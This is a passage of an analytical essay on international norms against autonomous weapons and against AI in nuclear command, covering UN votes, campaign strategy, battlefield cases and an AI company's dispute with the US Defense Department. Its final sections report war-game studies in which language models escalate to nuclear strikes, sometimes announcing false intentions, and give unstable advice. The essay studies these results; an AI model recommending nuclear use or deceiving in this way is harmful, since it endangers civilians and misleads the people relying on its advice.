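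The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The campaign's supporters therefore also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, though not a binding one. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. Weeks later the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, approved the first resolution on the subject. It has approved one every year since.

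| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| **2024** | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| **2025** | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| **2026** | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly confirmed the first three resolutions with 152 votes in 2023, 166 in 2024 and 164 in 2025, when six states voted against and seven abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). By Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb, a norm reaches its tipping point when about a third of states accept it, which would be 64 or 65. The first resolution already had more than twice that many votes. The resolutions have also become more demanding. The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), whereas the 2026 resolution called for negotiations outright and still gained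 seven votes.

The states that matter most have moved the other way. Russia has voted against the resolution every year. In 2023 it complained that the resolution sought to undermine the Geneva convention, according to the UN's account of the meeting, reproduced in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. In October 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. A French researcher quoted in the article calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The opposition extends beyond the wording on weapons. In December 2025 the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against a resolution that only arranged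 informal discussions of military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

A government gives up little by voting for talks, so the number willing to negotiate on an actual draft is a better measure of support. That number was 42 in September 2025. It rose to more than 70 during the experts' meeting in March 2026, after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. In early September the experts adopted by consensus a final report that included elements a treaty could contain. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report was "significantly watered down" but left open the possibility of a treaty.

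The convention's five-yearly Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by objecting to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About a hundred countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed (Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want such weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian.

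Delegates at the UN talks agreed to spend two more years working to "develop" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president's statement that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The experts may recommend making the instrument binding, but nobody has promised that it will be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)), while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because members have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument rather than discuss what one might contain. But the consensus rule that weakened this mandate will also apply to whatever the experts write.

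### Landmines, dignity and a duty of control

The campaign against autonomous weapons modelled itself on the campaign against landmines, which led to a treaty in 1997. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of children who had lost their legs, and their main argument was that a mine cannot tell a child from a soldier. When talks in Geneva failed to produce a ban, sympathetic governments moved the negotiations elsewhere and adopted the treaty without the United States, Russia or China. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compare autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers and conclude that the campaign copied a strategy suited to a different problem.

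Rosert and Sauer write that a successful campaign describes its issue in simple, concrete and emotional terms. Everybody can imagine being blind, but autonomy is abstract, and an attack without an operator leaves the same wounds as one with an operator. They also doubt that autonomous weapons are bound to break the laws of war. The campaign argued that machines would be unable to distinguish civilians from combatants, but that depends on the machine and on where an army sends it. A Harpy attacking a radar on an empty coast may endanger no civilians. The argument also weakens if recognition software improves.

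They therefore think the campaign should argue from human dignity. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, because the machine cannot understand what death means and treats the victim as a pattern that matches a description. This objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake, so it could support a taboo in Tannenwald's sense. But a gunner who shells a map reference twenty kilometres away does not consider the dignity of the people there either. And if a machine would kill fewer bystanders than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier would, the bystanders' families might reasonably ask whose dignity the rule protects. The argument is strongest against weapons that target particular people or kinds of people, and it barely applies to those that shoot down missiles.

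The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restricting the rest. A rule that no machine may choose a person to kill is short enough that it might pass Schelling's test, in which people write the rule down separately and see whether their versions match. It would still leave hard cases, such as attacks on tanks and trucks with people inside.

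Sauer prefers a treaty that obliges armies to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than one that lists forbidden weapons. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand and influence an attack well enough to be responsible for it. Sauer grants that a ban on killer robots and a duty of control could be two ways of stating the same rule, but thinks the duty suits the problem better because it applies to any weapon, including ones not yet invented, and does not require a navy to scrap its missile defences.

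However, "meaningful" human control has no obvious minimum. The Geneva draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and at a meeting in January 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for either this or meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of WILPF. If ten officers separately wrote down how much control is appropriate when defending a trench, they would probably give ten different answers. A duty like this can work as law, with courts and manuals filling in the detail, as they do for doctors' duty of care to patients, but it is much less useful as a limit that enemies can observe without talking to each other.

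Rosert and Sauer also advise staying in the Geneva convention and challenging its consensus principle, so that a majority could decide. This looks harder after the November conference than it did in 2020, because a government that will hold up the agenda over observers is unlikely to give up its veto. Negotiating outside the convention would be faster. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argues that the major military powers support long mandates in Geneva in the hope of keeping the General Assembly, where they have no veto, from acting. But recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty, which was negotiated outside the convention, show the limits of that route. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, stayed in the treaty while they felt safe, but announced in 2025 that they were leaving because they wanted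 mines in case of an invasion.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss doubt that diplomats are making the norm. In a 2018 article they argued that armies settle what counts as appropriate by designing, testing and using weapons, and that law follows later. Air defence is the clearest example. Its crews have worked for decades with systems that identify targets, and their job has shrunk to supervising. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification. No government proposed a prohibition afterwards. If this arrangement counts as human control, armies have already set a low standard for it while diplomats are still trying to write one.

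A norm can still form against a weapon that armies already use routinely, however. By 1918 every major army in Europe was using gas routinely, and seven years later governments banned its use in war. Armies had also laid landmines for generations before many governments banned them in 1997. Still, Bode and Huelss are right that delay makes a ban harder to achieve, since each year more officers have careers, training and tactics that depend on machine targeting.

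### The military case against a prohibition

The best military argument for autonomy is jamming. An operator steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and the enemy can drown out the signal, so that the drone crashes or flies on blind. A drone that finishes the attack by itself does not need the signal. This matters most to the weaker side. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and a weapon that lets one person do the work of ten helps it to survive. (There is another remedy for jamming, a drone that unrolls a thin optical cable behind it, but the cable limits its range and can snag.)

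Speed is a second reason, and few campaigners dispute it in the case of missile defence. If fifty drones arrive at once, people cannot approve each shot. A rule that allowed machines to defend a ship but not a platoon would need a good justification.

Some roboticists and lawyers add a moral argument for autonomous weapons. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, and a machine has none of these. And since it can be replaced, it can wait longer before shooting, to be surer of its target. Airmen of the 1920s and 1930s also promised that bombing would be humane, which is a reason to be suspicious of the argument but does not make it wrong. Nobody outside the armed forces has the data to check how often today's systems mistake civilians for soldiers.

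Russia, as quoted by Sauer, holds that "faithful implementation" of existing law is enough. The laws of war already apply, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The ICRC replies that commanders cannot easily meet these duties with a weapon whose effects they cannot predict or limit. Someone who launches such a weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where.

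The hardest objection to answer is that a prohibition might restrain only honest states. An army that keeps its human operators while the enemy secretly removes its own loses battles, and may never be able to prove why. Sauer accepts that the weapons' military value is very high, but argues that the risks are greater, both to human dignity and to stability between states whose weapons react to each other faster than people can. A general who is losing a war will find the risk of instability remote. But self-interest could lead the armed powers to support a prohibition. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. The great powers came to value the stigma on gas once it had become a poor state's weapon. They could come to value a stigma on cheap drones that hunt people for the same reason, although they had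 better weapons than gas and do not yet have anything better than the drones.

### Libya and Ukraine

The most famous candidate for the first use of an autonomous weapon is described in one paragraph of a March 2021 report by the experts who monitor the UN's sanctions on Libya. It concerns fighting in 2020, when the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The experts wrote that drones had hunted down retreating convoys. They named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. They wrote that such systems had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

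It is well established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not that it chose its own targets there. Its maker had advertised its ability to recognise targets, but an operator can also fly it by hand, and the experts did not explain how they knew which mode the soldiers had used. They also did not report that it had killed anyone while acting alone. The head of the company later said that an operator has to approve an attack. Journalists noticed the paragraph only at the end of May 2021, more than a year after the events. By then there was no wreck, recording or witness that could settle the question, so even if the drone did attack on its own, hardly anyone saw it and nobody can confirm it, unlike the bombing of Hiroshima.

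Autonomous features are used much more in Ukraine, but most fall just short of letting a weapon select its own target. Both sides use drones that an operator locks onto a target on the screen, and that then steer themselves through the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the link. Claims of greater autonomy come from interested parties. New Scientist reported in October 2023 that Saker, a Ukrainian company that sells drones, said its drones had attacked Russian equipment without an operator on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself.

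According to CNA, campaigners were saying by late 2026 that drones able to strike independently had been used "in some select instances", but not widely. Anews notes that it is often unclear from public information how much people were involved in a particular attack. At the Geneva conference, some campaigners suspected that Russia was obstructing the talks to avoid criticism of its own use of such weapons. That is possible, though Russia had opposed a treaty for years before it invaded Ukraine.

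No stigma followed either case, for several reasons. The facts were in doubt, so everyone could withhold judgment. No rule existed that a government could be accused of breaking, as Germany was in 1915 and Syria in 2013. The people whom the Kargu-2 may have attacked were fighters in a war that few outsiders followed, and in Ukraine much of the world sympathises with one of the users. A video of an autonomous strike would also look like the many videos of other drone strikes online.

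Human operators flew the drones in the attacks that have caused the most outrage. Around the city of Kherson, Russian crews have used drones to chase people on bicycles and in ambulances, and in 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that these attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. These attacks are awkward for the campaign for human control of weapons, because the crews had full control, could see their victims on a screen, and attacked them anyway. Human control does make it possible to punish someone, which might not be possible when a machine makes the decision. But campaigners may find it difficult to turn horror at drones into horror at autonomy.

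### What developers refuse to sell

Companies could in principle adopt limits that governments will not. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its principles.

A more serious confrontation came a year later, between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Under a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic allowed the military to use its Claude models for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete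 Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

The department argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes in dispute, that the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans, and that a commander could not wait in an emergency for a supplier to interpret its own terms. Whatever one thinks of the administration, there is a democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's usage policy. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, that relying on them to do so endangered soldiers and civilians, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It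 also argued that the government could have bought from another supplier instead of punishing one for declining a term.

The government did buy from another company, OpenAI, which announced its agreement within hours. OpenAI called a ban on directing autonomous weapons one of its red lines, but its published terms applied the ban only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

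The episode is mixed evidence of a norm. A company gave up a large customer over a limit that the department said it had no plans to cross, which suggests that neither wanted the public to think it was building killer robots. But Amodei did not call such weapons abhorrent. He wrote that they might prove critical for national defence and offered to work on making them reliable. His objection resembles the view that editing embryos is unacceptable "at this time", and it would lapse when the models improved. Refusals by large AI companies also cover only part of the field, because the software that steers a drone into a truck can be small, and engineers in Kyiv or Moscow can write it without those companies' permission.

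### Convention or taboo?

Russia and Ukraine show no sign of forming a convention in Schelling's sense, in which each side holds back because the other does. People still choose most targets in the war, but probably because the software makes mistakes and human operators are good at their job. When jamming gets worse, each side automates a little more.

A narrower convention may be possible between the large powers, covering weapons that could start a war by accident. Navies that send out unmanned vessels could agree that these will not fire first, much as the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their warships in 1972. The rule would limit one act in one place, and crews on the other side would notice a violation immediately.

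The signs of a taboo are somewhat better. One sign Tannenwald looks for is who has to justify themselves. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required developers of some autonomous weapons to get approval from senior officials, with exemptions for uses such as defending a base against missiles. That put the burden of proof on the people who wanted the weapons. Governments that oppose a treaty rarely defend letting machines kill people. They say that existing law is enough, or that a person remains responsible, and the Kargu-2's maker gave the same kind of answer. These answers suggest that they expect people to object to letting machines kill.

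Public opposition is less firm than campaigners suggest. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries, which the campaign publicised in 2021, about six in ten people opposed the use of these weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to support them when told that the weapons would protect American troops better than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them too. Press, Sagan and Valentino found the same pattern for nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo, however, had leaders like Truman and McNamara who thought first use was wrong whatever it might achieve. No head of a major military power has yet taken that position on autonomous weapons, and without access to private discussions nobody can tell how many of their officials feel constrained.

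There is now an inhibition about saying that machines choose whom to kill, but it is much weaker than the inhibition about using a nuclear weapon. It could grow stronger if governments adopted the simple rule against machines that target people, because campaigners could then accuse a violator of breaking a specific rule, as critics of gas could after the 1899 declaration.

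## Could a prohibition form around AI in nuclear command?

A prohibition has begun to form. Most nuclear-armed governments have promised in some form that a person, not a machine, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No other limit on AI is as short or as widely supported by the states it would bind. But outsiders can't check whether a government is keeping its promise, and the promise doesn't cover most of the ways software could push a leader towards a launch.

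### Where AI could enter the chain

Nuclear command involves more than a leader giving an order. Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, lists its functions under US doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces afterwards. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred systems for these jobs, and many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them.

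Suppose satellites pick up what may be a missile launch. Software combines their signals with radar data, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. Intelligence analysts add what they know about the enemy's forces and intentions. The leader hears a short list of options that planners wrote earlier, takes advice and chooses. Communications networks carry the order to the crews, who launch the missiles. AI could help people or replace them at any of these stages, but a promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons rules out only the case in the last row of the table.

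| Stage | What AI could do | Does "a human decides" forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Combine satellite and radar signals and judge whether they show an attack | No |
| **Intelligence** | Find enemy submarines and mobile launchers, or predict what an enemy will do | No |
| **Planning** | Draft strike plans and check them for errors | No |
| **Advice** | Compare the options and recommend one | No, if a person makes the final choice |
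| **Communications** | Route messages around damaged links | No |
| **Launch** | Order an attack without a person's decision | Yes |

The risks of AI vary greatly with the stage at which it is used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than sixty specialists, who thought AI less risky in research and potentially extremely risky in advising decision-makers. AI outside the command chain can also add to the risk. Shanahan worries that if one country's software could reliably find another's submarines, the second country might fear losing its weapons and be tempted to use them early.

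Specialists disagree about how much AI nuclear forces already use. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. Participants at the February 2026 meeting assumed that some components already contained AI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add it. Secrecy makes the disagreement hard to settle, and specialists may also partly mean different things by AI in nuclear command. One person could count a program that predicts when a cable will fail, while another could call it maintenance.

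### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to the United Nations promising to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. As Shanahan points out, they did not mention AI. But the word "informing" made the promise broad, because it covers warning and intelligence as well as advice. Taken literally, the promise would require a human role in nearly every row of the table, although "involvement" could mean a very small role.

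Later versions were narrower. The US State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI but removed every reference to nuclear weapons from the final text. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover the information behind that decision. It was also not binding, and Biden had two months left in office. American law also calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but that AI would remain subordinate to humans.

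In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command. More than a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against. The United States had already promised human control, but governments often resist limits written by others even when they have accepted similar ones in their own words.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, find that seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise that humans will control them. North Korea has come close to promising the opposite. Its 2022 law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify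 whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under standing orders.

Russia is among the seven, but its position is less clear than China's or America's. It joined neither the 2022 paper nor the agreement in Lima. It also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior American arms control official, says the system was apparently built to launch all the remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost. He believes that Russia still operates it. Some accounts say that a few officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. If they are wrong, the Soviet Union automated the launch decision decades before any state pledged to keep it under human control, so there is no agreed record of restraint to build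 on.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were due to review it again in the spring of 2026. In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. But Kimball, writing in September, still found no agreed definitions, rules or means of accountability. He urged Trump and Xi to discuss the subject at their summit that month. Afterwards the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). These talks could include nuclear command, though they have many other subjects to cover.

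### A promise that costs little

Ford calls the Biden–Xi agreement "low-hanging fruit", since leaders had little desire to hand nuclear launch decisions to a computer anyway. AI Frontiers adds that dictators are even less willing than elected leaders to delegate. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

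Following this norm requires little sacrifice, so, as with the norms against blinding lasers and cloning babies, it remains untested until somebody has a strong reason to break it. The best reason would be fear that a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they gave an order. If a machine would retaliate anyway, the enemy would gain nothing by killing them. Schelling wrote a good deal about the advantage of limiting one's own choices in this way. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because those systems reduce human control.

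An automatic threat deters only enemies who know about it, so a government that built one for deterrence would have to reveal its own breach of the norm. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which suggests a different purpose. Leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning looked doubtful, instead of launching before the missiles landed. If that was the purpose, Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely, and a strict rule against such systems would have removed that safeguard.

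Ford can imagine another exception. Once an all-out nuclear war has started, each side would want to destroy the other's remaining weapons as fast as possible, a mostly mechanical task that a machine might do better than people. He compares this to putting a ship's missile defences on automatic when missiles are coming in. He admits that using a machine this way would contradict the Biden–Xi agreement, but doubts that anyone would care by then. However, a government would have to build and test such a system in peacetime, and its rivals could not be sure that it would stay switched off until such a war.

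### Checking the promise

The sensors that would detect a nuclear explosion can't show whether a person ordered it. In peacetime, an inspector who wanted to confirm that no machine could launch a country's missiles would need to examine its most secret software and procedures, and would learn how to disable them. A government could let foreign visitors watch two officers turn their keys in a drill, but that would not rule out a second route to launch that bypassed the officers.

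Kimball suggests measures that fall short of inspection. Nuclear states would make a formal, ideally binding, commitment, and their military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. Independent auditors would check that they follow good practice. States could also hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which are software blocks that stop AI from taking actions that lead towards nuclear use. These steps would probably make each country's systems safer, but they would do much less to reassure a suspicious rival, since a government can write a misleading report and choose its own auditors.

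Verification matters less when nobody gains by cheating. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a government needed some chance of being caught because secretly breaking the rule brought it 10 units. A leader who doesn't want to hand the launch decision to AI gains nothing by cheating, so will keep the promise even if nobody is watching. This changes if missiles become so fast or so accurate that waiting for a person looks suicidal. It also doesn't apply to the earlier stages of the chain, such as warning and planning, where the military value of speed gives governments the strongest reason to use AI and where they have promised least.

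### A person who follows the machine

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered as rocket flames. Petrov was assessing a warning, not deciding whether to launch. People often cite him as proof that a human must decide, but the promise to keep launch decisions human would not require a human in his role.

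Petrov distrusted a system he knew was new and unreliable, but officers may find it harder to doubt a reliable one. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgment "automation bias," and Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the facts are unclear.

Better software can therefore make a mistaken war more likely. Suppose that a warning system gives a convincing false alarm once in ten years, and that officers catch 99 out of 100 such alarms. The chance that one gets past them in any year is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in a thousand years. Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms to one in fifty years, but officers trust the system more because it is right so often, and catch only 90 out of 100. The yearly chance doubles to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or once in five hundred years. Officers would have to catch more than 95 out of 100 for the new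 system to lower the risk.

These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, but conventional warfare offers some hints. Ford describes press reports that Israeli officers in Gaza, under pressure to produce more targets, sometimes approved the suggestions of a system called Lavender without questioning them. An American operator using the Maven system could reportedly approve 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without it, which leaves 45 seconds for each instead of two minutes. Ford says that he can't judge these reports from outside, and that the systems may have just made the operators better at their work.

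A president would have slightly longer. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response, and expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which radars detect late, to cut this to less than ten. It also notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed some of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them. One of the specialists who met in February 2026 similarly argued that the slowness of diplomacy between people helps to calm a crisis.

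According to AI Frontiers, leaders are unlikely to defer to a machine because politicians are too confident in their own judgment. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a president would ask a chatbot whether to launch, but it is less convincing when he doesn't know where the advice came from. Shanahan thinks decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive, since an analyst may have used it to write a summary that someone else put in a briefing. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That rule would be more useful than another declaration about launch, though other countries would find it just as hard to check.

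The fluency of current systems adds to the difficulty. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, argue that people assume a machine that speaks like a thoughtful adviser has weighed the evidence and the moral issues, when it has produced statistically likely text. They also fear that leaders could use such a machine to avoid responsibility for going to war. A leader who says the system recommended an attack has still made the decision, in the sense that Biden and Xi agreed on, but may feel less responsible for it.

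### The case for letting AI help

Many specialists who oppose letting machines launch nuclear weapons still want AI in other parts of the chain of command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Shanahan, who thinks the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, accepts that AI could improve early warning, warhead safety and the monitoring of arms control agreements.

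Ford argues that AI could give the president more choices in a nuclear crisis. American planners prepare a limited set of strikes in advance, and the president has a few minutes to pick one. If he asked to spare a city or add an airfield, the staff might not have time to work out the consequences. An AI tool might show him within seconds how the changed plan would work and how many civilians it would kill. Ford concedes that experienced advisers with days to think would do better, but a president facing an incoming attack won't have that time. On this view, AI could leave more room for moral judgment because the president could ask for something less terrible than the prepared strikes.

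In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants American planners to use AI models of Chinese decision-making to predict how Beijing would respond to an attack. In his example, the model estimates that if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, there would be a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input, and people would still decide. He thinks that if AI can predict an enemy better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

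It is hard to test whether AI can make such forecasts. Forecasters learn how good they are by comparing thousands of predictions with what happened, and no two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war. No one could show that the 10% in Peters' example should have been 3% or 30%, yet a number on a screen looks more exact than an adviser's "probably not". Ford himself doubts that machines can manage escalation, which depends on the fears and ambitions of particular leaders. His proposal is easier to defend because engineers can test calculations of blast, fallout and casualties against physics.

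### Do AI models share the aversion to nuclear use?

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested this by having several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, run invented countries in a war game. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models in that study are now several generations old.

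The best-known result comes from a February 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, which produced the headline that AI turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The models took the roles of leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Both sides also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

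The 95% is the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side reached a limited nuclear strike on a military target or went higher on the scale. Two of the higher options are only threats, such as targeting the enemy's cities and demanding surrender. Payne reports three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three came from games that went no further, the share with actual use would be 17 of 21, or 81%. The game also included accidents, which sometimes pushed a choice up the scale by one to three steps. The share with deliberate use may therefore be somewhat lower than 95%, but it would still be very high.

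All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a smaller choice by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. Payne concludes that the models treated total destruction as the important line and battlefield nuclear use as ordinary escalation, so their line was much higher than the one governments have kept since 1945. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

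The rules explain some of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a big enough lead won the game. The scoring did not count civilian deaths. Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 crossed the 95% study's nuclear line in every deadline game it played but in only 17% of its others. Some of the instructions also came close to calling for a nuclear strike. In one scenario the models read that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered".

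Payne's games had no human players, so they don't show whether models are readier than humans to start a nuclear war, although AI Frontiers called a newspaper headline to that effect accurate. American officials rarely came near nuclear use in the crisis games of the early 1960s, but they played under different rules. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

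Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got a very different result. Their experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five actions to a real nuclear state, with no score and no opponent. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this often would help make such threats normal.

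The answers were also unstable. Researchers put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike an average of 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States in an otherwise identical crisis. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But a model that changes its answer when asked the same question again is a poor adviser, and a president who heard only one answer would not know that the next might differ.

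A taboo is easiest to distinguish from calculation when a nuclear strike would be useful and go unpunished. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) came closest to testing that case. In its game, only the model's side has nuclear weapons, the enemy cannot retaliate, and the model makes a single choice in the last round. In one version, the model's side is already certain to win, so launching only removes any doubt. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in all 30 English runs of that version. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs.

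Sonnet never launched when the prompt for the same version was in Japanese. The prompts contained no moral terms, but Sonnet often used them in its reasoning. In the English runs, it launched in one of the 13 where its reasoning included words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. In a further test with an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have influenced what the models learned, although none of their reasoning mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Five of the nine models launched at high rates in every language.

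Games like these may reveal little about the advice a model would give in a real crisis. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the question as a move in a board game. A model that launches in a board game may only be playing to win, as people do when they invade countries in Risk. But military planners also use war games and hypothetical cases, so a planning tool would get many questions in this form.

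GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen's study, crossed the nuclear threshold in 64% of its games in Payne's, and launched almost every time in Touchent's. Human respondents also change their answers with the scenario, but these swings are very large. The models produce both moral objections to nuclear weapons and Cold War arguments for using them, depending partly on how the question is worded. Relying on such systems to refuse would be a mistake.

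### A convention or a taboo?

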